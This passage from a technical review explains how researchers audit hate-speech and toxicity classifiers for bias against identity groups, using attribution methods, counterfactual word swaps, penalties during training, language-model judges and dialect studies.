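| "I am Muslim" | 72 | 28 | 94 |
| "I am Jewish" | 33 | 5 | 86 |
| "I am Buddhist" | 11 | 2 | 23 |
| "I am Christian" | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| "Sono musulmana" (Muslim, feminine) | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| "Sono musulmano" (Muslim, masculine) | 78 | 46 | 94 |
| "Sono ebrea" (Jewish, feminine) | 47 | 5 | 95 |
| "Sono ebreo" (Jewish, masculine) | 67 | 17 | 95 |

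The means hide large differences between models. The three English classifiers averaged 33 for "I am Jewish", but their individual scores were 9 (word counts), 5 (embeddings) and 86 (language model). At a threshold of 50, only the language model, the most advanced of the three, flags the sentence. All three learned from the same posts, so the language model's extra bias probably comes from its pre-training. Pre-training can also reduce bias. For "I am Muslim", the word-count model gave over 90 and the embedding network gave 28.

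In German, the means for Buddhists, Christians, Jews and Muslims all lay between 18 and 23. These similar means may not reflect fairness, because the highest figure for each sentence was 48 or 49, which suggests that one model hardly responded to the words. That model was probably the embedding network, which classified only 48% of ordinary test posts correctly and gave very different results when FRA retrained it.

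On average, the three models wrongly flagged 60% of all the harmless English sentences with terms for Muslims, 51% of those with "gay" and 38% of those with "Jew". For most other groups, false positives were rare. However, the models missed 11–20% of the insults aimed at these three groups, compared with about half of those aimed at most others. The associations that lead the models to block harmless comments by Muslims also help them catch more abuse against Muslims, so an auditor who measured only false negatives would conclude that the classifiers favored Muslims.

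These rates are useful for comparing terms, but not for estimating how often a classifier would flag real posts. The English models correctly classified 93–94% of ordinary tweets but only 70–76% of the invented sentences.

FRA then used LIME to find which words were responsible. The English language model gave "love all Irish. Muslims" a 94% probability of being offensive. "Muslims" scored 0.77 toward "offensive", "love" scored 0.10 in the other direction, and "Irish" had almost no effect. The model gave "I am a lesbian" a 95% probability, and "lesbian" scored 0.79 toward "offensive". The counterfactual swaps had already shown that identity terms mattered, and LIME also showed that, in a sentence with two of them, nearly all of the effect came from one.

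A regression over all the English test sentences gave a broader ranking. The words that raised the predictions most were general ones such as "disgust", "hate" and "stupid", followed by the terms for gay people, Jews and Muslims. "Someone", "if" and "thinks" also ranked near the top, most likely because they appear with "hate" in one of the templates. "Primitive", which the researchers had included as an insult, lowered the predictions. Such a ranking depends on both the test sentences and the classifier, so an auditor should check surprising words in other sentences before drawing conclusions.

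### Training a classifier to rely less on group names

Attribution scores can also help to correct a classifier. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They scored its words with a form of occlusion called Sampling and Occlusion, or SOC, which works in three steps:

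1. Replace the words around the target word with others that a language model suggests.
2. Mask the target word and record how far the score for "hate" falls relative to the score for "not hate".
3. Repeat with other replacements and average the results.

The average shows what the word contributes regardless of its immediate neighbors. The 20 highest-scoring words included slurs, but also "mosques", "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". The list also included "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", which have no obvious link to hatred. They begin with the same letters as a racial slur, and BERT probably splits them into fragments that start the same way. An auditor has to separate such artifacts from real associations.

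To reduce the associations, the team added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

new loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is the SOC score of a group name w, the sum covers the group names in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The formula squares the scores, so a score of 2 adds 16 times as much to the penalty as a score of 0.5. The classifier can still use a group name together with the words around it, because the penalty applies to an average over many neighboring words.

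The team tested the result on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the group names. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations. The table compares the penalty with deleting the names from all texts. F1 combines recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds, with precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful.

| Training method | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | News articles passed |
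|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 69.4% | 90.1% |

Ordinary BERT wrongly flagged about 2,800 of the articles. Deletion and the stronger penalty each cut this to about 1,200, but only deletion lowered recall. Training with the penalty took about four times as long.

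The ranking of word scores also changed. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places and "homosexuality" fell 1,368, while words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose into the top 20. "Mosques" fell 260 places although it was not penalized, so some of the effect spread to related terms. But low scores for the penalized words are poor evidence of success, because training pushed those scores down directly. The news articles are better evidence, since the penalty did not use them.

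Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments and reported confirming two of four claims, though their figures support a slightly different verdict. On Gab, the weaker penalty raised the share of news articles passed from 70.5% to 74.6%. Recall was also 10 points higher than with deletion, although they say they could not confirm the recall claim. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, they report confirming an improvement, but the share of news articles passed fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The penalty probably helps on Gab, but its benefit on Stormfront is doubtful.

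### When a group name is proper evidence

A defender of these classifiers could object that group names are real evidence of hate speech. Hate speech is usually defined as speech that targets a group, and a classifier that ignored group names could not distinguish "I hate women" from "I hate oranges". Recall fell when Kennedy's team deleted the names, which supports this point.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, answer the objection by replacing the single attribution score with two:

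- **Necessity** is the probability that a flagged text stops being flagged when another word takes the word's place.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that a similar text without the word, which the classifier does not flag, becomes flagged when the word goes in.

If a classifier flags "I hate women", the auditor can estimate the necessity of "women" by replacing it, and perhaps some other words, to get versions such as "I hate mornings". If the classifier no longer flags eight out of ten versions, necessity is about 0.8. To estimate sufficiency, the auditor keeps "women" and replaces other words, which gives versions such as "I met women". If the classifier still flags three out of ten, sufficiency is about 0.3. The replacements come from a language model that the researchers trained only on harmless text. Otherwise, the model might put a new insult next to "women", and the auditor would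 wrongly attribute the classifier's decision to the group name.

A good hate speech classifier should give group names high necessity and low sufficiency. The team tested six BERT classifiers trained on three datasets labeled for either hate speech or abuse in general. They calculated both scores on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a published set of test sentences. They then measured how many of HateCheck's neutral and positive sentences about the same group each classifier flagged.

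| Training data and label | Group | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | women | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | women | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% |
| Davidson, hate | Muslims | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% |
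| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% |
| Vidgen, hate | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% |
| Vidgen, abuse | Muslims | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The first two rows answer the objection. The classifier treats "women" almost as it should, because the word is usually necessary for a hate speech label but seldom enough. The word "Muslims" is usually enough, and the same classifier flags 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims. The definition of hate speech is the same for both groups, so it cannot justify the difference.

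Low necessity leads to a different kind of error. The Founta abuse classifier, which had the lowest necessity for both groups, flagged 37% of HateCheck's hostile sentences about objects, such as complaints about cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity and flagged none. Abuse does not have to target a protected group, so lower necessity is reasonable for classifiers with abuse labels, and they had it in five of the six comparisons in the table.

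For an auditor, the text matters as much as a word's occlusion score. Occlusion on a hateful sentence measures roughly how necessary a word is to the classifier's decision. With a good classifier, "Muslims" should therefore score high in a call for violence against Muslims, but the same score in "I live with two Muslims" is evidence of bias.

Balkır and colleagues also found that ordinary attribution scores can miss the distinction. "Muslims" had nearly equal SHAP scores in two of the abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, but one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. In another classifier that flagged 78%, the LIME score for "Muslims" was about zero. SHAP does better across all 12 rows of the table than these examples suggest. The correlation between the share of harmless sentences flagged and the average score for the group name is 0.95 for sufficiency, 0.76 for SHAP and 0.62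 for LIME. These figures are rough because they cover only six classifiers and two groups. Sufficiency also has an advantage, because placing "Muslims" among harmless words is nearly the same test as running harmless sentences about Muslims.

### Praise that raises a toxicity score

Words other than the group name can also affect a classifier's decisions differently for different groups. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) studied this with sentiment (how positive or negative a text is). They call a classifier unfair if it ignores or overuses a feature like sentiment for some groups. They tested a public RoBERTa model trained to make fewer errors on harmless mentions of identity.

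No single word stands for sentiment, so word attribution could not measure its effect. The team used a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which needs access to the model's internals. They wrote sentences of the form "They are …" with 100 adjectives for each of five levels, from very negative to very positive. The average of the model's internal vectors for 50 of these sentences gives a direction that represents one level of sentiment. They then moved the vectors of 1,000 random tweets a tiny step in that direction:

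concept score = tweets whose toxicity score rises / all tweets

They repeated this with 100 random selections of sentences and averaged the results. For "They are …", the average score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and zero for the rest, as one would hope.

The pattern changed when the sentences named a group. With "Women are …", the toxicity score still responded only to negative adjectives. With gay people, black people or Muslims as the subject, the concept score stayed high even for very positive adjectives, so adding a sentence like "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation tends to make the model rate it as more toxic. With "Disabled people are …", the model did not respond even to very negative adjectives. An auditor who looked only for identity terms with high scores would miss this failure, because a classifier that fails to detect insults against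 disabled people may give the word "disabled" no weight.

The concept score counts how many tweets move but not how far, so a high score can reflect changes too small to alter any decision. It also requires the examples to have something in common. A mix of very negative and very positive adjectives raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.11 on average, almost as much as the 0.12 for negative adjectives, but its concept score was only 0.01. The group results also come from a single sentence pattern. They show that a model can still treat groups differently after training to reduce bias, but an auditor would need to run full sentences through the model to learn how many decisions this affects.

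### How many influential words name a group

In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) counted how many of a toxicity classifier's most influential words referred to protected attributes. These are characteristics such as race, religion and sex, and the law restricts unequal treatment based on them. The classifier was a BERT model from Detoxify, a widely used open-source library, trained on Wikipedia comments. It assigned a 0.88 probability of being toxic to two sentences that praised a modern city where nobody judges gay people.

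The team ran integrated gradients on the 36,148 test comments that the model labeled toxic. They averaged each word's scores over its occurrences and kept the top 400 words. SHAP produced a list with 307 of the same words, a much closer match than methods usually reach on single texts. Integrated gradients took about 0.2 seconds per comment and SHAP took 30 seconds, so this many comments would take two hours with integrated gradients and 12 days with SHAP.

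The number of protected attributes among the 400 words depended on who labeled them:

| Labeler | Words tied to a protected attribute |
|---|---|
| First expert | 72 (18%) |
| Second expert | 66 (17%) |
| Crowdworkers, by majority vote | 108 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 93 (23%) |
| Fixed list of 51 identity terms | 9 (2%) |

The paper's headline figure of 23% comes from GPT-3.5's labels, while the experts' labels put it at about 17%. Even 17% is a large share, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of bias because the labelers decided only whether a word refers to a protected category. A racial slur would count just as "gay" does, although a toxicity classifier should respond to slurs.

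To reduce the model's reliance on these words, the team either deleted them from the training data or deleted every comment that contained one, then retrained the model. Deleting the comments cut the number of protected words in the top 400 from 93 to 37, and deleting only the words cut it to 40. Accuracy hardly changed. The largest reduction was 79%, from 76 words to 16, on a dataset of employees' reviews of companies.

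New words often replaced the old ones. Of the 37 protected words that remained, 21 had not been among the original 93. In a classifier that labels political posts as positive or negative, 16 of the 200 most influential words for "negative" were protected attributes. After the team deleted those words and retrained the classifier, the top 200 again included 16 protected attributes, 14 of them new. An auditor who checked only the original 16 would have found two left and concluded that the deletion had almost completely worked.

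Greco and colleagues measured success by counting words, using the same attribution method and labeler that had chosen which words to delete. The count shows that the retrained models rely less on words that GPT-3.5 recognizes as protected attributes, but, as with FixOut, it does not show whether their errors are spread more evenly across groups.

### Choosing the list of identity terms

All of these tests depend on which words count as identity terms. The fixed list in the NLPGuard comparison, drawn from earlier research including work by Dixon and colleagues, matched only nine of the 400 influential words. GPT-3.5 added some proxy words, such as "headscarf", which it assigned to religion. But its agreement with the two experts was only moderate to substantial, so a person should still review its labels.

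Kennedy and colleagues built their list from the data by training a logistic regression on the Gab posts and picking 25 group names from its most heavily weighted words, including less obvious ones such as "allah", "brown" and "whites". Only ten of the 25 also ranked high in a model trained on the Stormfront posts, so a list made for one classifier may not suit another. Such a list also leaves out groups that a classifier wrongly ignores, such as disabled people in the sentiment study. An auditor can address both problems by starting with a fixed list of legally protected groups and adding influential words from the classifier under test.

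Error rates can also differ between forms of the same word. FRA found that the English models produced more false positives on "gays" than on "gay". The German word-count model produced fewer on the feminine word for "Muslim" than on the masculine one, while the embedding network produced more. The researchers also warn that a German word list without "Asylant" or "Flüchtling", two words for asylum seekers and refugees, could miss a source of bias. Some writers deliberately avoid the expected words, for example by typing "Juice" for "Jews", so an auditor has to update the list as usage changes.

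### Newer moderation models

All the attribution studies above used models about the size of BERT, so their results are not evidence about the much larger language models that can now do the same job. People still cite some of the older figures in policy discussions. Kolman (2025), in *Protection of fundamental rights in the EU legal framework for artificial intelligence*, presented the 2022 scores for "I am Muslim" and the other English statements at a roundtable on EU law. The scores match the original report, but they come from classifiers that the researchers built for that study.

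More recently, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 explanation variants with measured unfairness, in experiments that included prompted Llama and Qwen models. Auditors can also run the template test on a current model, because it needs only the model's outputs. A test the size of the English one would take about 7,300 calls to a prompted language model, or several times as many if the model's answers vary between runs.

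## Do word scores track measured unfair treatment?

A list of influential words, like the one NLPGuard produces, doesn't show whether a classifier treats anyone unfairly. To find that out, researchers have to measure the unfairness separately and compare it with the word scores, text by text. Wang and colleagues did this for hate speech classifiers in a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. They tested whether attribution scores can pick out unfair predictions, identify the fairest of several models, and help train a fairer one.

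### The comments and the classifiers

The study uses two collections of comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* describes the first as an exact replica of the data that Jigsaw released for a public competition, and Perspective API's website traces that competition's data, about two million comments, to the Civil Comments platform. Readers of about 50 English-language news sites wrote the comments between 2015 and 2017. Results that agree across the two collections are therefore weaker confirmation than if the collections had come from different sources.

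The team drew test comments from Civil Comments, with 2,000 each about black people, white people, men and women, and 1,000 about each of three religious groups. Every comment mentions only one of the groups under comparison. Two of the classifiers were fine-tuned (BERT and RoBERTa) and three were prompted (Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B). On the comments about race, BERT was right 78% of the time, Qwen3-4B 70%, and Qwen3-8B, the largest of the five, only 59%.

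Three of the 16 explanation variants are raw attention, attention rollout and attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much can flow from a word to the output. Plain gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT account for eight more, since each is used once with the L2 norm and once with the mean. Occlusion, with and without its sign, accounts for two. The last three are KernelSHAP; DecompX, which tracks each word's share of the vectors through the network; and progressive inference, which records how the model's prediction changes as it processes more of the text. DecompX ran only on the fine-tuned models and progressive inference only on the prompted ones, so each model had 15 variants.

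### Two numbers for each comment

The first number is sensitive token reliance, the attribution score of the identity term in the comment:

reliance(x) = φ_t(x), where t is the identity term with the largest |φ_t(x)|

The second is individual unfairness, by the formula that averages the swapped versions first:

unfairness(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

Here f is the classifier's output and each x′ is a swapped version of the comment. The study reports unfairness on a scale from 0 to 100. For race, BERT averaged 3.17 and Qwen3-4B averaged 2.55, so a swap changes the output little for most comments.

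If a scoring method works, comments with high reliance should also have high unfairness. The team measured this with the correlation between the two numbers, which they call the fairness correlation. It is 1 if the numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They calculated it separately for comments the model labeled toxic and those it labeled not toxic, because otherwise a method could do well just by giving higher scores to one class.

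### Which scores found the unfair predictions

The table gives the fairness correlation for comments about race in Civil Comments. It also gives each method's comprehensiveness, the faithfulness measure based on deleting the top-scoring words.

| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Comprehensiveness, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, unsigned | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 22.5 |
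| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 | 20.1 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| DeepLIFT, L2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 4.7 | 12.4 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
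| DecompX | 0.40 | – | 16.1 | – |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepLIFT, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Progressive inference | – | 0.03 | – | 10.3 |

Only occlusion and the L2 variants did reasonably well on both models. Attention matched occlusion on BERT but did much worse on Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns for gender and religion, in a sentiment task, and in two language models not trained to follow human values.

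Even a correlation of 0.32 can be enough to decide which comments to check. When the team ranked Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about race by the L2 norm of the gradient, the top half had an average unfairness of 5.02 and the bottom half 0.09, so the top half contained about 98% of the total unfairness. The scores were much better at separating fair predictions from unfair ones than at predicting how unfair each prediction was.

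Some of this success may come from finding uncertain predictions. In the toy toxicity classifier, replacing "gay" with "straight" changes the probability far more in the comment about a friend than in the one with two "idiots", only because the friend comment's probability is closer to 0.5. Gradients also shrink when a model is nearly certain. In such a classifier, an auditor could find the comments a swap affects most by looking for probabilities near 0.5, without calculating attribution scores. Ranking comments this way is worth trying first, with gradients used only if they do better.

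### Why unsigned scores did better

Individual unfairness has no direction, because a swap that lowers the probability by 0.3 counts the same as one that raises it by 0.3. Suppose four comments contain the word "black":

| Comment | Signed score | Unsigned score | Change under swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

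The correlation with the changes is 0.98 for the unsigned scores and −0.10 for the signed scores. The signed scores put A and D at opposite ends, although the classifier treats both comments very unfairly.

In the real results, however, the sign made little difference. The two occlusion variants differ only in the sign, and their correlations were nearly equal on both models. Perhaps this is because identity terms push most comments in the same direction, toward "toxic".

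The larger differences between the L2 and mean variants probably come from cancellation within each word's gradient, as in the tests with planted tokens. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, describes a similar problem at the level of groups. Two groups can get similar outputs even though the contributions behind them differ, because positive and negative differences cancel.

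Two effects of a word can also actually offset each other inside the network. The output then doesn't change and nobody is treated differently, but the L2 norm will still be high. A high unsigned score is therefore a reason to test a comment, but only swapping the word shows whether the output changes and in which direction.

### Why faithfulness did not predict the result

The most faithful method is not necessarily the best at finding bias. On BERT, DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, but only a middling fairness correlation. Across the 15 methods in the table, the correlation between comprehensiveness and fairness correlation is 0.19 for BERT and 0.47 for Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues advise against using faithfulness scores to choose a method for a bias audit.

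The paper gives two reasons why faithfulness results don't match the fairness correlation. First, faithfulness tests evaluate the scores of all the words in a text, while the fairness correlation uses only the identity term's score, so a method can rank "idiot" and "disgusting" correctly and still give "black" the wrong score. Second, faithfulness tests mask words, while the measure of individual unfairness replaces one group's term with another's.

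A third difference between comprehensiveness and fairness correlation is how they respond to the sign of a word's score. Dropping the sign from occlusion cut its comprehensiveness on BERT from 13.2 to 0.8 but slightly raised its fairness correlation. Without signs, the top-scoring words include some that support the prediction and some that oppose it, so deleting them together hardly changes the output. This lowers comprehensiveness but doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know how much the identity term matters.

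### Choosing the fairest of several models

A public body comparing vendors might want to choose the classifier that relies least on identity terms. To test this approach, the team compared seven versions of each fine-tuned model: the original and six that were each treated differently to reduce bias. For each prompted model, they compared four prompts, including one that told the model to imagine a world without bias.

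They averaged the unsigned reliance scores over a validation set of 500 comments (200 for religion) and ranked the versions by this average, from lowest to highest. Then they compared this ranking with the versions' average individual unfairness on the test set. As a baseline, they ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the same validation comments.

The baseline ranked the prompted models' versions in exactly the right order. No attribution method matched it consistently, although some did well in particular cases, such as the gradient's L2 norm for race and religion in BERT. The baseline was also the best at identifying the single fairest version. Since many attribution methods take more computation than the swaps, Wang and colleagues recommend against using them for this purpose.

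They suggest that treatments to reduce bias also change how attribution scores behave, which makes the scores hard to compare between versions. A simple example shows how this could happen:

| | "black" | "white" | Term masked | Reliance on "black" | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model A relies more on the word but treats the two groups identically. Adding copies of each text with the race terms swapped to the training data could easily produce a model like A, because this teaches the model to give both versions the same label, not to ignore race terms. Gradient norms also depend on the scale of the embeddings. If a developer doubles all of a network's embeddings and halves the weights applied to them, every output stays the same but every gradient with respect to the embeddings is half as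 large.

Neither approach predicted group error gaps better than chance, not even measuring fairness on the validation set. A group's false positive rate depends only on the harmless comments about that group, and its false negative rate only on the toxic ones. A validation set of a few hundred comments contains few of either, so an auditor who wants to compare false positive rates needs a larger labeled sample.

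### Training against reliance on identity terms

The team also trained models with a penalty on identity terms' scores, similar to Kennedy and colleagues' penalty but based on the average reliance on the identity terms in a text. They tried several values of α, the strength of the penalty, usually from 0.01 to 100, and kept the one with the best balance of accuracy and measured fairness on a validation set. The method still depends on direct measurements of unfairness, because the right penalty strength can't be determined from the attribution scores alone.

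The penalty reduced the gap in false negative rates (the share of toxic comments about each group that the model misses) for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. With integrated gradients, for example, BERT's gap for race fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in false positive rates (the share of harmless comments about each group that the model wrongly flags) rose from 1.0 point to more than 3, even when the team chose α to keep this gap small.

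Training on swapped copies reduced individual unfairness more than the penalty alone. In BERT, average individual unfairness for race was 1.47 with the best penalty in one comparison, 0.55 with swapped copies, and 0.001 with both. The team reports no accuracy for the combined models, and a model that gives every text the same output would score zero on unfairness.

Making explanations look more reasonable doesn't necessarily make a model fairer. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to focus its attention on the words people had marked as reasons for a label. As they increased the strength of this training from zero to its maximum, a measure of overlap with the marked words rose from 0.02 to 0.57. The AUC for telling toxic from normal posts that mention identity groups barely changed,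 staying between 0.711 and 0.722. At the strength they chose, the model did better than ordinary BERT on one measure of bias (0.835 against 0.757), about the same on another and worse on a third (0.714 against 0.762).

### Looking for bias after the penalty

Developers can train models to hide their reliance on sensitive words from some explanation methods. A penalty on attribution scores could accidentally do the same, lowering the scores without removing the bias. To check for this, Wang and colleagues repeated the fairness correlation test on BERT models they had trained with the penalty to reduce racial bias.

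Occlusion scores, signed or unsigned, still worked, and so did the L2 variants of the gradient, input times gradient and DeepLIFT. Attention became much less reliable, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. Integrated gradients also got worse when the penalty used gradients. The mean gradient, already nearly useless, hardly changed.

An auditor should therefore find out whether a vendor used attribution scores in training and, if so, audit with a different method, preferably occlusion. These tests covered only penalties meant to reduce bias, so they don't show how well occlusion would work against a developer trying to hide bias.

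### Language models as judges

Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased would be easier than calculating word scores. The team tested this approach on Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about race, using Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, as judges. They either asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the prediction, or told it to list the five words that had influenced the prediction most and counted the prediction as flagged if the list contained a race term.

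| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked about bias | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked about bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, L2, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own predictions as biased, and those were much fairer than the rest. It had labeled all 86 comments toxic, so it may have been reacting to offensive content. GPT-OSS-120B was better at picking out unfair predictions, but the 399 it flagged contained only about 17% of the total unfairness. The five-word lists captured around 70% of the unfairness while flagging about half the predictions. Asking for ten words instead of five gave worse results.

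Both judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better. But *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation make language models more likely to judge a text biased, though some judges were about ten times as robust as others. That study concerns bias in a text rather than in a classifier's decision, but an auditor using a language model for either task should test it on clean and misspelled copies of the same comments.

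### What the scores add to a swap

The main limit of these results is that the study covers only known identity terms. An auditor with a list of such terms can usually swap them and measure individual unfairness directly. Comparing two groups this way takes two runs of the classifier per text, the same as occluding one word. Attribution therefore saves almost no computation when the term is known and the swap makes sense in the text. It is also less exact than direct measurement, since its scores had a correlation of 0.66 at best with the measured unfairness.

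Some swaps don't make sense, though. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a good classifier should treat them differently. Other swaps require changing more than one word. If an auditor changes "Christians" to "Jews" in "Christians go to church", "church" has to change too. Occlusion can still score a word in such cases, but someone has to decide whether the classifier should have relied on it.

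Training a classifier to ignore swaps that should change the label can make it miss toxic comments. Garg and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier to give nearly equal outputs when identity terms in a comment are swapped. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught. One author judged that for 27 of them, the swapped version deserved a different label. The author found no such cases among the 20 toxic comments that only the new model caught.

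In the same study, the average change under a swap in harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002 for the 35 identity terms used in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for terms left out. An auditor who tested only the developer's list would therefore find almost no bias, even though the training had hardly helped people whose groups were missing from the list.

Wang and colleagues also tried scoring only five pronouns, such as "he" and "her", while still measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender. The correlations between word scores and unfairness barely fell. This is encouraging for auditors who can't list every gendered word, but pronouns are among the most common gendered words, and the test did not cover proxy words like "mosque".

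Attribution adds most when it covers words that nobody thought to list. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, combine the gradients of two models for this purpose. One is the classifier under test. The other is trained to guess the gender associated with a text, and its gradients show which words carry information about gender. In simplified form, the measure is

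P = Σ_i (sensitivity of the classifier to word i) × (gender information in word i)

P is high when the classifier reacts to words that reveal gender, whether or not they are on a list. In the data, the second model gave weight to "social", "architecture" and "cheated" as well as "she" and "woman".

Crowdworkers looked at 900 wrong predictions from each of two datasets and decided whether each prediction seemed biased. The table gives the correlations between P and their judgments.

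| Measure | Predicting occupations | Detecting toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All words weighted equally | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Counterfactual swap | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| List of gendered words | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Second model | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Second model, multiplied by embeddings | 0.44 | 0.37 |

With a fixed list, gradients did only slightly better than swaps. Most of the improvement came from the second model. This result supports using attribution to search for unlisted words. But the crowdworkers saw only a text and a prediction, not how the classifier would have treated another person, so the table measures agreement with apparent bias rather than unfair treatment.

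Krishna and colleagues also prove that P is zero when it counts only protected features and the model satisfies statistical parity. Statistical parity usually means that each group gets each outcome at the same rate, but their proof assumes that changing only the protected feature leaves the output the same. The fraud classifier that gives weight to "mosque" but none to "Muslim" meets that condition, even though its error rates differ greatly between groups. The second model could help reveal this by marking "mosque" as informative about religion, but the developer would need texts labeled with the writers' religion to train it.

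## Bias without identity words: dialect, biographies and official records

A classifier can treat a group worse without reacting to identity terms, because dialect and circumstances also affect the words people use and the words others write about them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a variety of English spoken by many, but not only, black Americans. Neither sentence contains an identity term that an auditor could swap for another. The auditor has to compare the classifier's scores on texts from different groups first, then look for the words that explain the difference.

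### African American English marked as offensive

Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers: one of about 25,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and one of about 100,000 labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter accounts don't usually state the user's race, so they estimated each tweet's dialect with an existing model that links the words in 60 million geolocated tweets to census data on race. They also ran the classifiers on other tweets, including some by people who had reported their race in a survey.

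| Measure | African American English or black authors | White-aligned English or white authors |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate for "offensive", smaller collection | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| False positive rate for "abusive", larger collection | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive", other tweets by dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive", other tweets by self-reported race | 20.0% | 13.5% |

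The last two rows are evidence of bias only if the average tweet is equally offensive in both groups, which the team assumed.

Accuracy alone would have hidden the bias, because it was measured against the labels of crowdworkers, who had marked most of the tweets in African American English as offensive. The classifier trained on the smaller collection matched their labels on 94.3% of those tweets and on 87.5% of the tweets in white-aligned English.

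Those labels were part of the problem. In a separate experiment, workers judged whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. They answered "yes" 42.5% of the time without further information, 33.1% when the instructions included the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% when the instructions included the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers only to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the original labels were too harsh, the actual false positive rate is higher than 46.3%, because the table counts a harmless tweet as a correct detection whenever the crowdworkers also called it offensive. Workers' own attitudes seem to explain little of this. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), the correlation between holding racist beliefs and rating posts in African American English as racist was only 0.089.

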